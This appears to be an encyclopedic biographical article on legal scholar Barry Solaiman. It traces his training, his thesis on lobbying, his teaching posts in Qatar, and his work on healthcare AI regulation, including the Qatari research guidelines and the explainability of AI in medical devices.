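# Barry Solaiman: career and work in health law and AI regulation

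## Who Barry Solaiman is and how he trained as a lawyer

Barry Solaiman is a British legal scholar who works on health law and the rules for artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine. He edited the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* (2024) with the Harvard law professor I. Glenn Cohen, and he led the project that wrote Qatar's first national guidelines for using AI in healthcare research. He did this work at the College of Law of Hamad Bin Khalifa University (HBKU) in Doha. BMJ Future Health's *The world can learn from Qatar* reported in April 2026 that he no longer worked there. He qualified in general and commercial law and wrote his doctorate on political lobbying in Westminster.

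Health law, which universities also call medical law or healthcare law, covers patient care, clinicians, hospitals and medical research. It determines what a patient must know before agreeing to an operation, who may see a medical record, and when a hospital must pay for a mistake. Much of it comes from other branches of law. For instance, a claim against a careless surgeon usually falls under tort, the law of civil wrongs.

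Some of these rules are legally binding, and anyone who ignores a statute, regulation or court order risks a fine, damages or the loss of a licence. Non-binding guidelines, or soft law, carry no penalty of their own. Ministries and professional bodies publish them, and people follow them because they are useful or because an employer, funder or ethics committee requires it. A judge in a negligence case may also treat them as evidence of what competent clinicians do. Governments often turn to guidelines while legislation lags behind. In *Developing a Legal Framework for AI in Qatar and Beyond*, Solaiman described the Qatari guidelines as an interim way to close some of the gaps in the law.

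### Degrees, the Bar and a student-run journal

Solaiman grew up in northeast England and took his first degree there, an LLB at Newcastle University, in 2010. The LLB is the standard undergraduate law degree in England, but it alone does not license graduates to practise. At the time, graduates who wanted to become barristers, lawyers who specialise in courtroom advocacy, took the Bar Professional Training Course, which taught advocacy, drafting and court procedure. Solaiman took the course in 2011 at BPP University, a private institution, according to his Hamad Bin Khalifa University staff page, *Dr. Barry Solaiman*.

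Solaiman was called to "the London Bar" in 2011, according to an early speaker biography from Hamad Medical Corporation, Qatar's main public hospital group. This presumably means the Bar of England and Wales, whose four Inns of Court, the societies that admit barristers, are all in London. Call gives a person the title of barrister. To practise, a newcomer must also complete pupillage, a period of supervised work that normally lasts a year, and hold a practising certificate. Many people stop at call and use the qualification in teaching, business or government. Solaiman's biographies mention no pupillage, chambers or clients, and he would have had little time for them, since by 2012 he had a master's degree (LLM) in international trade and commercial law from Durham University and in 2013 he was working as a teacher in Hong Kong.

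He then did a doctorate at Cambridge, where he helped run the *Cambridge Journal of International and Comparative Law*. Postgraduates in the law faculty had founded it in 2011. In *CJICL Vol. 4(1) Now Published*, its 2015 editors-in-chief, Maurício and Hart, called it unusual among academic journals in being both peer reviewed and student-run. They thanked Solaiman as one of six managing editors who led teams of student editors. He became Editor-in-Chief for 2015–16. By September 2016 he shared the post with Catherine Gascoigne, and the two announced through the University of Cambridge Faculty of Law (2016) that Edward Elgar would publish the journal from 2017. Under the deal, the journal went from three issues a year to two, narrowed its contents to international law and was renamed the *Cambridge International Law Journal*. His later biographies use the new name for his editorship, although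 the journal adopted it only after his listed term.

Some of his work at the journal was closely related to his own research. The *Editorial* that opened the fifth volume in January 2016 discussed rule-making and highlighted public participation and transparency. At about the same time, he reviewed the essay collection *The Funding of Political Parties* with reference to the British, Canadian and American elections of 2015 and 2016.

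### The thesis on lobbying

Lobbying is the attempt to persuade the people who make law and policy. Any citizen may do it, and The Week's *The big business of lobbying in Westminster* calls it a vital part of democracy. It is also an industry, and the article cites a 2007 estimate by the Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament, that it was worth £1.9 billion and that lobbyists approached the average MP about 100 times a week.

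Solaiman's supervisor was Stephanie Palmer, a barrister who teaches public law and human rights at Cambridge. A short profile, *Stephanie Palmer* (2025), lists public health law among her research interests, but the thesis dealt only with Parliament and the Government. *Evaluating Lobbying in the United Kingdom* starts from two criticisms of lobbying, that it is corrupt and that it undermines political equality. Solaiman argued that lawmakers, campaigners and academics had never agreed how far either criticism extended, how the two were related, or what they had to do with the British model of democratic government. When he presented the work at a seminar of Cambridge's Centre for Public Law, he said this vagueness left discussions of reform poorly informed and "sometimes misguided".

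The word "corruption" is hard to apply when nobody has taken a bribe. In the criminal sense, it implies a bargain in which someone pays and an official delivers. Most lobbying involves no such bargain, so the word either fails to describe what people object to or is stretched to cover anything they dislike. The American law professor Lawrence Lessig discussed a similar difficulty in *Institutional Corruptions* (2013), using the example of a legislator who accepts a campaign contribution while doing the contributor a favour. He noted that three quarters of Americans believe money buys results in Congress, and that the vast majority of them call that corruption. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, whose work Lessig was discussing, would not apply the label so readily.

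Writers in this American tradition shifted their attention from guilty individuals to institutions. They ask whether an influence, even a lawful one, pulls a legislature or an agency away from its purpose. Solaiman built on that literature to develop his own framework, which he called institutional diversion. The new name has a practical advantage, since someone can allege diversion without accusing anyone of a crime.

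The framework has three parts, and an analyst works through them in order:

- Part 1 is a set of elements for picking out a particular concern about lobbying and describing the issues beneath it.
- Part 2 is a test of whether that concern diverts a public institution from its purpose. For decision-makers in Parliament and the Government, Solaiman takes the critical purpose to be acting in the public interest, and he uses two criteria to detect a diversion from it, integrity and objectivity.
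- Part 3 consists of guidelines for designing a remedy.

Following this order helps avoid the common habit in this field of starting with a favourite remedy, such as a register of lobbyists, and looking for the problem afterwards.

Integrity and objectivity are also two of the seven Nolan principles, the official standards of conduct for people in British public life. Integrity means that office-holders avoid obligations to anyone who might improperly influence their work, take no decision for private gain, and declare their interests. Objectivity means deciding impartially, fairly and on merit. The principles resemble soft law in that they are standards and not a statute, but Boo (2024) points out in *The Integrity Mismatch* that codes of conduct and employment contracts incorporate them.

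For the guidelines in Part 3, Solaiman interviewed the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists, the independent official who oversees the public register that Parliament created in the Transparency of Lobbying, Non-Party Campaigning and Trade Union Administration Act 2014. He used the interview to identify the practical and political limits a reform must fit within to have much chance of success. One interview is a narrow base for general guidance, and the registrar was in charge of the scheme that critics wanted to replace. But few people were better placed to know what the scheme could and could not do.

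### Trying the test on Greensill

The Greensill affair happened too late for the thesis, but the test applies well to it. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, David Cameron, the former prime minister, was working for the finance company Greensill Capital. He repeatedly messaged former ministerial colleagues and senior officials, urging them to support the firm financially. According to Ross, in *The lobbying industry is still getting away with it*, he secured several high-level meetings but no money, and the company collapsed the following year. It had paid him about $10 million in salary, bonuses and shares over two and a half years. The registrar's office investigated for five days and concluded that he had broken no rules. The 2014 Act applies to consultants who lobby for clients, and Cameron was lobbying for his employer.

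Commentators described the affair as corruption. An LSE article on it described "gaping holes" in the country's "anti-corruption defences", although none of the facts above amounts to a bribe. Someone using Solaiman's framework would first define the concern more exactly, as one about access. A former head of government could put his company's case directly to ministers in a way that other firms could not, and the public found out only later.

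The question of diversion then concerns the ministers and officials, because they hold public office. On integrity, nothing in these facts shows that any of them stood to gain. It is harder to say whether they felt they owed something to their old leader, and the official definition covers obligations as well as money. On objectivity, a minister who grants a meeting because of who is asking has not treated applicants impartially, but the government refused the support, which suggests that it made the final decision on merit. Under this test, therefore, diversion is plausible in the granting of access, but there is little sign of it in the outcome. This complaint is more precise than "corruption" and suggests remedies that deal with access, such as disclosure of approaches by in-house lobbyists.

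Marcial Boo, in his paper for the think tank Demos, objects that the Nolan definition treats integrity narrowly, as a matter of conflicts of interest. He was not writing about Solaiman, but the objection also applies to the thesis's criterion if it has the official meaning. In the example, ministers who gave a former colleague special treatment could pass the integrity test simply because they had no stake in the company, and many people would find that too lenient.

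"The public interest" is also open to dispute. Cameron could have argued that supporting a lender in a pandemic served it, and careful analysts might disagree about whether he was right. Solaiman's criteria partly address this problem because they concern how a decision-maker reached a decision rather than whether it was wise. But someone still has to judge what counts as impartial treatment when one applicant is a former prime minister.

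Critics of the British rules also disagree about whom a remedy should bind. Elizabeth David-Barrett, who directs the Centre for the Study of Corruption at Sussex University, argues in the International Bar Association's *Lax lobbying rules leave standards in public life 'under severe strain'* that stricter rules should apply to the people being lobbied, because they signed up for public service. Her view is consistent with a test that looks at decision-makers. Solaiman's later proposals concentrate on lobbyists and what they tell the government. In *Lobbying in the UK*, Solaiman (2023) called for replacing the existing transparency regime, including the separate system that Scotland set up in 2016. He wanted a stronger register of professional lobbyists, with the same terms for Westminster and the devolved administrations, and a central public website for advocacy on specific legislative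 proposals. The website could show what lobbyists had argued about a bill, which a list of names and meetings does not.

Westminster has shown little interest in a wider register. A 2024 report by a House of Commons committee recommended keeping the 2014 Act's "limited focus on consultant lobbyists". The committee attributed calls for a broader law to frustration with the government's quarterly declarations of ministers' meetings, and wanted fuller declarations every month. The campaign group Transparency International UK (2026) was still asking for a statutory register of all lobbyists, and complained that departments had described ministerial meetings in 2025 in empty phrases such as "to discuss trade strategy". Solaiman's thesis had warned that reforms tend to fail when they ignore political limits, and those limits have so far held back the register he proposed.

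Solaiman later devoted a book, *Lobbying, Democracy and Public Trust*, to the framework. It opens with a chapter called "What Is Institutional Diversion?" and later sets out a "Diversion Guide" for analysing the problems of lobbying. Solaiman accepts that lobbying can encourage citizens to take part in politics and can lead to better-informed law, but he objects that wealthy and influential people get more access than most to the system that makes everyone's laws. HBKU paid for the open-access edition.

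Sources differ on the date of Solaiman's doctorate. HBKU's staff page gives 2018, but the university's research portal dates the thesis to 1 August 2017. According to BMJ Future Health, he moved to Doha in 2017 after completing the PhD, and the staff page lists him as an assistant professor from that year. He may have finished the thesis in 2017 and formally received the degree in 2018, but this is a guess.

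## Posts and teaching in Qatar, 2017 to 2026

In 2017 Solaiman joined the law school at HBKU, a research university in Education City, a district of Doha where Qatar Foundation, a national non-profit organisation, also hosts branches of foreign universities. The school was two years old and had no graduates yet. In his first years there it was called the College of Law and Public Policy, and HBKU later shortened the name to the College of Law.

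The college's first degree was the Juris Doctor (JD), an American-style law degree for students who already have a bachelor's degree in any subject. HBKU created the programme with Northwestern University's law school in Chicago. Saleem (2015), in *HBKU launches Juris Doctor law programme*, reported that it would last three years and take 20 students in its first year. The curriculum included healthcare from the beginning, along with energy, finance and media. By March 2018 the college had about 40 students, 65 to 70 per cent of them Qatari, according to Saleem (2018), in *Admissions for HBKU Juris Doctor program open*. The first class graduated that year. One graduate, Khalid Al-Ansari, told HBKU that he had done internships in government, healthcare research and corporate law.

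Qatari law draws on three traditions, according to HBKU's profile of the college: civil law, the continental European tradition of comprehensive codes; common law, the English tradition in which judges' decisions make much of the law; and sharia, or Islamic law. Solaiman had trained in England, so he arrived knowing the common law far better than the system his students would work in.

He told BMJ Future Health that he had come to help develop a new law school and that "we achieved it." The college now offers a JD, two master's degrees and a doctorate. It remains small, with 99 students and 124 alumni in November 2026 according to HBKU's *News and Insights* page, or about 14 graduates a year since 2018.

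The dates below come mostly from Hamad Bin Khalifa University's staff page, which still lists his last two posts there as current. The Northwestern entry and the end dates for those two posts are based on the evidence about his departure discussed further down.

| Dates | Post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2025 | Assistant professor of law | HBKU College of Law |
| 2021–2024 | Assistant dean of students | HBKU College of Law |
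| From 2021 | Adjunct assistant professor of medical ethics in clinical medicine | Weill Cornell Medicine-Qatar |
| 2024 to early 2026 at the latest | Associate dean for academic affairs | HBKU College of Law |
| 2025 to early 2026 at the latest | Associate professor of law | HBKU College of Law |
| By April 2026 | Adjunct lecturer in media law and ethics | Northwestern University in Qatar |

An adjunct post is a part-time or secondary teaching appointment. Solaiman held the Weill Cornell one alongside his full-time job.

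### From lobbying to health law

Health law was a new field for Solaiman, and he does not seem to have publicly explained why he took it up. His interest in lobbying may be one connection. According to his HBKU research profile, the "healthcare lobby is the most powerful in the world" and affects many of the laws that governments make. BMJ Future Health's 2026 speaker biography, *Barry Solaiman*, also links his interest in lobbying reform to the industry's influence on health policy.

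The superlative is hard to test. Drug makers, insurers and hospitals are among the biggest spenders on federal lobbying in the United States, but spending is only a rough measure of influence, and most countries publish no comparable figures. The connection makes sense, because a health ministry offers plenty of material for studying whether outside pressure turns public institutions away from their purpose. But both biographies date from well after he had become a health lawyer, and neither gives this as his reason for changing field.

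A more ordinary explanation is that the college had promised to teach healthcare law and had few staff. In an early biography for a conference in Doha, Solaiman, then a new assistant professor at Hamad Bin Khalifa University, listed his specialisms as healthcare law, injury law and constitutional law. Injury law includes claims for medical malpractice, and constitutional law continued his doctoral work. He later told Hospitals Magazine, in *WCM-Q’s Intersection of Law and Medicine series highlights legal, ethical perspectives*, that "there was a need in the region generally for legal expertise" in healthcare. He was explaining a particular project rather than his own career, but this reason fits the timing better than the remark about lobbyists. He also continued to work on constitutional law after taking up healthcare law.

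### The 2018 Healthcare Law course

In spring 2018 Solaiman taught Healthcare Law, a course he had designed, which was open only to JD students. It compared law and policy in the United Kingdom and Qatar. The university's press release, which Zawya published, lists the course topics as organ donation, mental health, pregnancy, death, medical malpractice, medical research, bioethics and the governance of the health system.

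Solaiman had been in Doha for less than a year, and twelve guest speakers covered the Qatari side. They included officials from the Ministry of Public Health, staff of the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime and of the insurer Q Life, and doctors who had helped develop the country's health policy. Suhaila Ghuloum, a senior psychiatrist at Hamad Medical Corporation, talked about mental health services, Qatar's 2016 mental health law and the difficulty of putting that law into practice. Ghuloum said that efforts to begin applying it were still under way.

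Students could, for example, compare Qatar's transplant law, which governs who may donate organs or tissue, with two British models. In 2018, Wales presumed consent to donation, as it had since 2015, while England still asked donors to opt in. The course ended with lectures and a visit to the Fahad Bin Jasim Kidney Center in Doha, whose director, Riadh Fadhil, had invited the class.

Ghuloum had doubted whether law students would care about mental health, and said their interest pleasantly surprised her. HBKU published her remarks to promote the course, so they are weak evidence of its quality. The guest list is more useful, as evidence of whom Solaiman was getting to know. He said he wanted "a two-way process" in which doctors and officials shared their knowledge with the college and the college later gave them legal analysis they could use in return. Two student groups at Harvard Law School,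 the European Law Association and the Middle East Law Students Association, also invited him to speak about the course.

Also in 2018, he became an adviser to the Ministry of Public Health, according to his HBKU staff page. The course may have led to this role, since ministry officials had come to his classroom, but he may equally have found his guests through contacts he already had at the ministry. He later worked with hospitals. Hamad Medical Corporation's *Dr. Barry Solaiman, PhD* mentions advice to local hospitals, and he sat on the ethics committee of Aspetar, an orthopaedics and sports medicine hospital, according to an old profile on the website of Qatar Foundation, HBKU's parent body. These biographies give no details of the advice, so his influence is difficult to judge.

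### Teaching law to doctors

In 2019 Solaiman's law college at HBKU also began teaching practising clinicians. It joined the Intersection of Law and Medicine, a programme that Weill Cornell Medicine-Qatar (WCM-Q), Cornell University's medical school in Doha, had started in 2015. Solaiman became co-director of the programme with Thurayya Arayssi, a professor of clinical medicine at WCM-Q.

The organisers surveyed healthcare practitioners in Qatar and the wider region and planned the sessions around their needs. They held three meetings a year for staff from public and private providers, including practitioners of complementary medicine. Qatar recruits health workers from all over the world, and those who trained elsewhere may have learned quite different rules about consent or confidentiality. The Ministry of Public Health and an American body, the Accreditation Council for Continuing Medical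 Education, accredit the sessions, and many health workers must complete accredited training to keep their licences.

The series moved online during the pandemic, which allowed more people to attend. One session from that period covered telemedicine. Al Bawaba's *WCM-Q Explores Legal Issues Arising From Boom in Telemedicine During Pandemic* lists I. Glenn Cohen, later Solaiman's co-editor on the *Research Handbook*, among the speakers.

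Ghuloum returned in August 2021, three years after her visit to the JD class, to speak at a session on mental health. The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper, reported that a main theme was the admission of patients who might seriously harm themselves or others but who refused care or could not consent to it. Solaiman, who had relied on guests for Qatari law in 2018, explained to local clinicians what the 2016 mental health law meant for such cases.

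The series also used the comparative method of the JD course. At a session on older people in January 2022, Jonathan Herring of Oxford University explained how England's Mental Capacity Act protects people who may be unable to make their own decisions. Suzanne Hammad, a research consultant, then described care in the Gulf, praising its welfare services and support for carers but criticising the poor regulation of domestic caregivers and governments' patchy implementation of their policies, according to Al Bawaba's *WCM-Q Discusses Law and Ethics of Care for Older People* (2022). The two talks complemented each other, because an English statute on capacity does little for an elderly person whose main carer is an unregulated domestic worker.

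The programme covered AI more as doctors began to use it. In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, the series held a webinar on the legal and ethical risks of generative AI, which produces text or images on request. The Peninsula gave the webinar's title as "Automated Healthcare: ChatGPT, Bing, Bard & the Law of Generative AI".

On 12 February 2026, speakers at a day-long symposium in Doha discussed who is liable when AI harms a patient. Besides the two directors, the speakers were Paul Campbell of HealthAI, an organisation concerned with regulation; the American law professor Sara Gerke; and Mohammed Ghaly, HBKU's professor of Islam and biomedical ethics. The Peninsula's *WCM-Q symposium explores law and ethics of AI harms in healthcare* (2026) reported that they covered the liability of doctors and of companies that develop AI devices, as well as Islamic bioethical views on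 liability. They finished by discussing how Qatar should develop its own liability rules.

Before the symposium, Solaiman explained to Hospitals Magazine why clinicians needed such an event (*WCM-Q to host “AI Harms in Healthcare” symposium*). He said that when he asks audiences at medical conferences who uses ChatGPT in their practice, about half usually raise a hand, which he called "a red flag". A show of hands does not distinguish doctors who used the tool to diagnose a patient from those who used it to tidy up a letter, and people who attend his talks may be keener on AI than their colleagues. Even so, hospitals would want to know if half their doctors were using a general-purpose chatbot for any part of their work.

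He has also said that the series directly affects how health professionals in Qatar practise. That is plausible, but the published accounts of the sessions cover speakers and topics, not what doctors did differently afterwards.

### The journal, the association and Harvard

In 2020–21, Solaiman was interim Editor-in-Chief of *Medicine and Law*, the journal of the World Association for Medical Law. The association began in 1967 at the University of Ghent in Belgium and brings together people who work on health law, medical ethics and legal medicine (the use of medical evidence in law). Its journal has published more than 2,000 articles by authors from over 100 countries.

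The association appointed him to its Board of Governors in August 2023, at its world congress in Vilnius. HBKU announced that he was the youngest governor and the first to represent the Gulf Cooperation Council, a bloc of six Gulf states that includes Qatar. He said the seat was a chance to present local perspectives internationally. BMJ Future Health still described him as a governor in 2026.

In 2024 he was a fellow of Harvard Medical School's Center for Bioethics, and he has since become an affiliate. Neither position is a professorship. The center's *Barry Solaiman, PhD* page also lists him as a member of a World Health Organization working group on regulatory considerations for AI in health. In 2025 the British Council gave him its Science and Sustainability Award. HBKU's *Dr. Barry Solaiman recognized for his research* reported that he acknowledged the law college's role in training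 lawyers for Qatar and the Middle East on that occasion.

### Leaving HBKU

He left the college within about a year of that award. BMJ Future Health reported his departure on 17 April 2026 without giving a date or reason, and neither appears to be public.

Other records narrow the period down. In November 2025 Solaiman was a principal investigator on an HBKU research project due to run until October 2027, which suggests that he had expected to stay. An HBKU directory still listed him in December 2025. By March 2026 he was missing from the law college's staff list, and by July he was also missing from a directory almost identical to the December one.

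Two events in February fall between those dates. One was the AI symposium. The Peninsula's 23 February report on it listed Solaiman's Harvard and WCM-Q roles but no HBKU post, although it listed one for Ghaly. The other was a Harvard webinar comparing how countries regulate AI in healthcare. Harvard College's *An International Comparison* listing dates the webinar to 20 February and includes Solaiman's old HBKU titles, probably from an older biography. The *An International Comparison* page of the Petrie-Flom Center, the Harvard Law School centre that co-organised the webinar, omits those titles and lists him as an adjunct lecturer in media law and ethics at Northwestern University in Qatar.

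Together, the records suggest that he left between December 2025 and late February 2026. He may have left a little earlier, because universities can be slow to update their websites.

Northwestern University in Qatar teaches mainly journalism and communication, and is separate from the Chicago law school that helped set up HBKU's JD. Northwestern's *Media Law & Ethics* course covers hate speech, blasphemy, copyright, defamation, privacy and freedom of information. Fahad Alhajri is the instructor for one listed class, so Solaiman presumably teaches other classes or terms. The course is closer to his early work on public law than to medicine. His 2026 biographies mention no full-time academic post.

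Several websites still list him at HBKU, including the university's staff page and the bioethics centre's page at Harvard. The job titles help to date these profiles. "Assistant dean" points to 2021–24, "associate dean" with "assistant professor" to 2024 or 2025, and "associate professor" to 2025 or later. But sources sometimes use outdated titles. Hospitals Magazine called him an assistant dean in its interview about the 2026 symposium, at least a year after he had left that post.

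He kept his ties to Qatari healthcare after leaving. In April 2026 the BMJ Future Health newsletter described him as "helping to write" the Ministry of Public Health's rulebook for healthcare AI. The phrase may refer to new work, or only to the research guidelines he had already produced at HBKU with the ministry's advice.

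## How he came to work on AI regulation

Solaiman was working on AI by 2020, three years after he moved to Doha. The topics Hamad Bin Khalifa University (HBKU) listed for his 2018 Healthcare Law course did not include AI. According to his HBKU staff page, he completed the Oxford Artificial Intelligence Programme at Saïd Business School in 2020 and a course on AI in healthcare at the MIT Sloan School of Management in 2021. Both are short courses that teach working professionals what the technology can do without training them as engineers.

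Solaiman was writing about AI before he took the second course. His preprint of an article on AI and remote care apparently dates from September 2020. His chapter with Mark Bloom on explainable AI came out in March 2022, but the newest European document they discuss is from July 2020, so they probably wrote most of it that year. The staff page gives no month for the Oxford course, so it may have prompted this writing or followed from it.

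Solaiman does not seem to have explained publicly what drew him to AI in 2020. In his 2026 interview with BMJ Future Health, he said that people seeking care are vulnerable and do not want to worry about "getting harmed by a machine we don't understand", which explains why the subject matters to him now.

The timing suggests that the pandemic and university funding both influenced him. In 2020 the pandemic was pushing medical appointments online, and both early papers concern technology for looking after patients at a distance. HBKU was also funding AI research, and Solaiman won a grant in its first round of thematic funding. HBKU's project record lists AI as the grant's main theme. But the grant began in June 2021, after he had started writing on the subject, so it better explains why he continued than why he began.

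### Remote care under existing law

Solaiman presented the first paper on 5 March 2021, as the opening speaker at a symposium on the cost of American healthcare and access to it. He discussed how AI could help more people get care without travelling to a clinic. The programme, The University of Memphis Law Review's *Diagnosing America's Healthcare System* (2021), also included talks on medication in prisons and ventilator allocation.

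In *Addressing Access with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Solaiman argued that American providers could already use AI to expand remote care within existing regulations. He advised them to strengthen their practices in data protection, informed consent and medical liability before new rules arrived. Even a heart monitor worn at home raises all three issues. The manufacturer may hold months of intimate readings, the patient may not realise that software is watching them instead of a nurse, and someone has to be liable if an alarm is missed.

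He called the article a "modest overview", and its position is cautious. It relies on hospitals and companies doing more than the law requires, although extra safeguards cost money and competitors can skip them. He later became more critical of the law itself, and in *From Bench to Bedside* (Solaiman, 2025) he called existing legal structures inadequate and often inconsistent. The two papers are not directly comparable, because the first covered the United States and the second covered several legal systems, but by 2025 he was asking for much more than good practice within the current rules.

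### Why explainability depends on the science

The second paper, *AI, Explainability, and Safeguarding Patient Safety in Europe*, was a chapter in a book on medical device regulation that I. Glenn Cohen co-edited. Solaiman and Bloom (2022) argued that European regulators should set minimum standards for explaining the outputs of AI in wearable devices and base those standards on what computer science can deliver.

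Wearables include smartwatches, chest belts and medical sensors. In one English pilot, NHS patients wore an armband that measured their breathing, oxygen, pulse, blood pressure and temperature. Software looked for warning signs and alerted the patient and a caregiver. Readmissions, home visits and emergency admissions fell.

The difficulty comes from the neural networks that many such systems use. Solaiman and Bloom explain these with a program that identifies a part of the brain from a scan:

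1. The program turns each pixel into a number for its brightness.
2. It passes the numbers through a series of "hidden" layers. The connections between layers have weights, which determine how strongly one number affects the next.
3. The final layer gives a score to each possible answer, such as cerebellum or frontal lobe, and the program chooses the highest.

The weights start out random. During training, developers supply images with the correct answers attached, and an algorithm works backwards from each error to adjust the weights. After many rounds the program becomes accurate. It is called a "black box" because an engineer can look up every weight and still be unable to say why the program chose "cerebellum". The answer depends on a huge number of weights at once.

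The two authors use "explainability" to cover both how a system works in general and why it reached a particular decision. Suppose a watch warns its owner of an irregular heartbeat. The manufacturer can describe in advance what the watch measures, what data it was trained on and how often it is wrong. But the owner and the doctor are likely to ask which features of last night's readings set off the warning, which is much harder to explain.

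The same gap makes it hard for patients to sue over a faulty device. They generally have to prove that a defect caused the harm, and even an expert witness may be unable to trace how a given input produced a given output. Solaiman and Bloom found little help in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 covers decisions made solely by automated means, whereas doctors normally use AI to inform their own decisions. They also cited scholars who read the GDPR as giving people a right to know how a system works but no right to the reasons for an individual decision. This part of the chapter is now out of date because, as Solaiman noted in 2025, the EU's highest court has since held that courts may have to weigh trade secrets against a person's right to "meaningful information" about the logic of an automated decision.

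Solaiman and Bloom thought the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI were too idealistic about the technology. Where a full explanation was impossible, the guidelines suggested auditing the system, communicating its capabilities clearly and tracing its decisions. They considered the first two achievable, since people can check training data and describe a device's limits. But developers could not yet trace a decision through a neural network's hidden layers as a law might require, so Solaiman and Bloom proposed a modest minimum that regulators would raise as the tools improved. One such tool, then in development, shows which parts of an image activate a particular neuron.

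They saw a more practical model in an NHS code of conduct that requires developers to state what type of algorithm they have built, how they trained it and how they tested it on outside data. Developers must also explain the algorithm's outputs to the people who rely on them.

Wearables make these issues more pressing because their data is often unlabelled. Some systems therefore use unsupervised learning, which finds patterns without being given correct answers and involves humans less. Still, Solaiman and Bloom warned against exaggerating AI's autonomy, since people choose the data, train the networks and apply the results.

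They overstated the evidence for this by listing "computing biases" among the human contributions. In an ordinary network, a bias is a number that the training algorithm adjusts along with the weights. The mistake does not undo their case for human responsibility, but it is awkward in a chapter that urges lawyers to learn how neural networks work.

Tying the legal minimum to current technology also has a drawback, because the most opaque systems may face the weakest requirements for explanation. A regulator could respond by requiring stronger proof that these systems work. Some drugs are already used on the strength of clinical trials, even though nobody fully understands how they work. The EU guidelines similarly suggested that systems with less human oversight should undergo more testing.

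In 2022, Solaiman and Bloom were concerned with AI systems that could not explain their recommendations. Generative AI chatbots now produce explanations readily, but Solaiman warned in 2025 that these cannot be trusted, because AI often invents evidence for its recommendations. A patient who agrees to treatment because of an invented reason has not given informed consent, so a rule that only required an explanation would not be enough.

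### The Qatar guidelines

Solaiman's grant ran from June 2021 to June 2024. He led the project, and his fellow principal investigators were the bioethicist Mohammed Ghaly and Mowafa Househ, who works on health informatics at HBKU. According to HBKU's one-page summary, *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Medicine & Health Technologies*, the project would produce a code of practice for health researchers, detailed accompanying guidelines, and a process for certifying research that followed both. It was to focus mainly on precision medicine, which uses genetic and other personal data to fit treatment to the individual.

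The *Research Guidelines for Healthcare AI Development*, published in 2025, run to about 50 pages and apply to healthcare in general. They also seem to include the principles intended for the code of practice, which are fairness, accountability and transparency. These are common in AI ethics, but the team adapted them to Qatar. Fairness here mainly concerns the shortage of Middle Eastern data in the systems that hospitals use. Accountability draws on Islamic bioethics, which holds humans responsible rather than machines. Solaiman also contributed to *AI and Healthcare Ethics* (Ghaly, El Akoum and colleagues, 2024), a report that discusses Islamic perspectives on medical accountability more fully.

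Most of the document is checklists for development, external validation (testing on data from outside the original project) and deployment, though researchers need not satisfy every item. Researchers record the system's purpose, the patients it is for, how they built it and the level of accuracy they consider acceptable. They also state whether their data processing complies with Qatari law, in particular the 2016 law on personal data, and describe any contact with the Ministry of Public Health.

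The questions about bias reflect Qatar's population, most of which comes from abroad. A team might, for example, train a program on Arabic and English medical notes to decide which patients need urgent attention. Many migrant workers in Qatar speak Nepali, Bengali or Malayalam, and the program could misjudge them because staff recorded their symptoms through an interpreter or not at all. Under the guidelines, the team would record gaps in its data by language, ethnicity and citizenship, which gives it a chance to fix the problem before a hospital buys the program.

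The Qatari project's approach closely resembles the NHS code that Solaiman and Bloom had praised. Under both, developers document their data, test the system externally and explain how it will fit into care. Whether or not he borrowed from the code directly, the project gave him a chance to put into practice the kind of rules he had recommended for Europe.

HBKU calls the result "Qatar's first national guidelines for the use of AI in healthcare research", while Solaiman calls the guidelines non-binding. They can be national in that they are for researchers throughout Qatar, without being legally binding. The data protection law that the checklist mentions applies regardless.

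Solaiman attributes the guidelines to his own team and describes the ministry as an official adviser that took part at all major stages, so the word "national" could mislead readers into thinking that the government issued them. In a Diplomatic Courier opinion piece, *A True Lifecycle Approach for Governing Healthcare AI*, he wrote that HBKU had worked "in partnership" with the ministry, which suggests a more equal role. The ministry's advice gives the guidelines some authority and makes later adoption easier, but does not make them government rules.

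The promised certification process got only as far as a prototype. The team built a mock website where researchers could complete the checklists and keep a record. The site worked technically, but in December 2025 Solaiman still considered it an open question whether certification was the best method.

One alternative was to attach the checklist to applications to institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects. The team decided that the guidelines should complement the boards' work, not replace it. Solaiman prefers a separate expert committee in the ministry or in a body it approves. He admits that it would be hard to find members who understand AI, medicine, law and ethics.

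Researchers would also need a reason to apply for certification. Solaiman suggests the ministry could require it for government funding or access to national health data. He also suggests it could serve as a defence when a system harms someone, perhaps alongside a scheme that compensates patients without proof of fault. That scheme would be essential, since without it an injured patient could lose a claim because a developer had kept good records.

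Solaiman calls the guidelines a strong "proof of concept", and they do show that a team can turn legal principles into practical questions for engineers. He does not say how many researchers have answered those questions or changed a system as a result. Those numbers would be better evidence that the guidelines protect patients.

### The handbook with Glenn Cohen

During the grant, Solaiman was also editing the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* with Cohen. According to a biography from April 2023, it was due out that year, but Edward Elgar published it in July 2024.

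The book covers the uses of AI in healthcare, the legal and ethical problems they raise, and how governments around the world have responded. Solaiman and Cohen grouped the legal problems under discrimination and health equity, data protection, data security, liability, informed consent, and intellectual property. These areas of law can conflict, as when a patient may need to examine an algorithm to prove that it discriminates but its owner claims it as a trade secret. The book also examines the influence of religious and secular ethical traditions, so its scope is wider than that of a survey of American and European law.

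HBKU's *Open-access title explores issues surrounding use of AI in healthcare* lists several contributors from the university, including Ghaly, the law professors Zachary Calo and Georgios Dimitropoulos, and Abeer Malik, a law college graduate then studying for a master's degree at Harvard. Malik later wrote a paper on EU law with Solaiman. The university made the book free to read online, which was particularly useful for hospitals and ministries without large libraries because academic handbooks are often expensive.

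Solaiman's Harvard profile calls the book "the leading book in the field", which reads like publicity. In 2025, he wrote that its survey of governance around the world had found very little progress on the underlying legal issues for healthcare.

### Virtual worlds, mental health and the WHO

Solaiman published two shorter studies of particular technologies in this period. One of them, *Telehealth in the Metaverse* (2023), deals with medical care across borders in the metaverse, meaning shared virtual worlds that people often enter through a headset. Patients have used online communities for information and support since the 1990s, and Solaiman cites evidence that frequent use is associated with better relationships with their doctors. Treatment is legally harder than support, because a doctor in London who sees a patient in Doha through an avatar needs to know which country's licensing,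 privacy and negligence rules apply. Commercial enthusiasm for the metaverse has since declined, but ordinary video consultations across borders raise the same questions.

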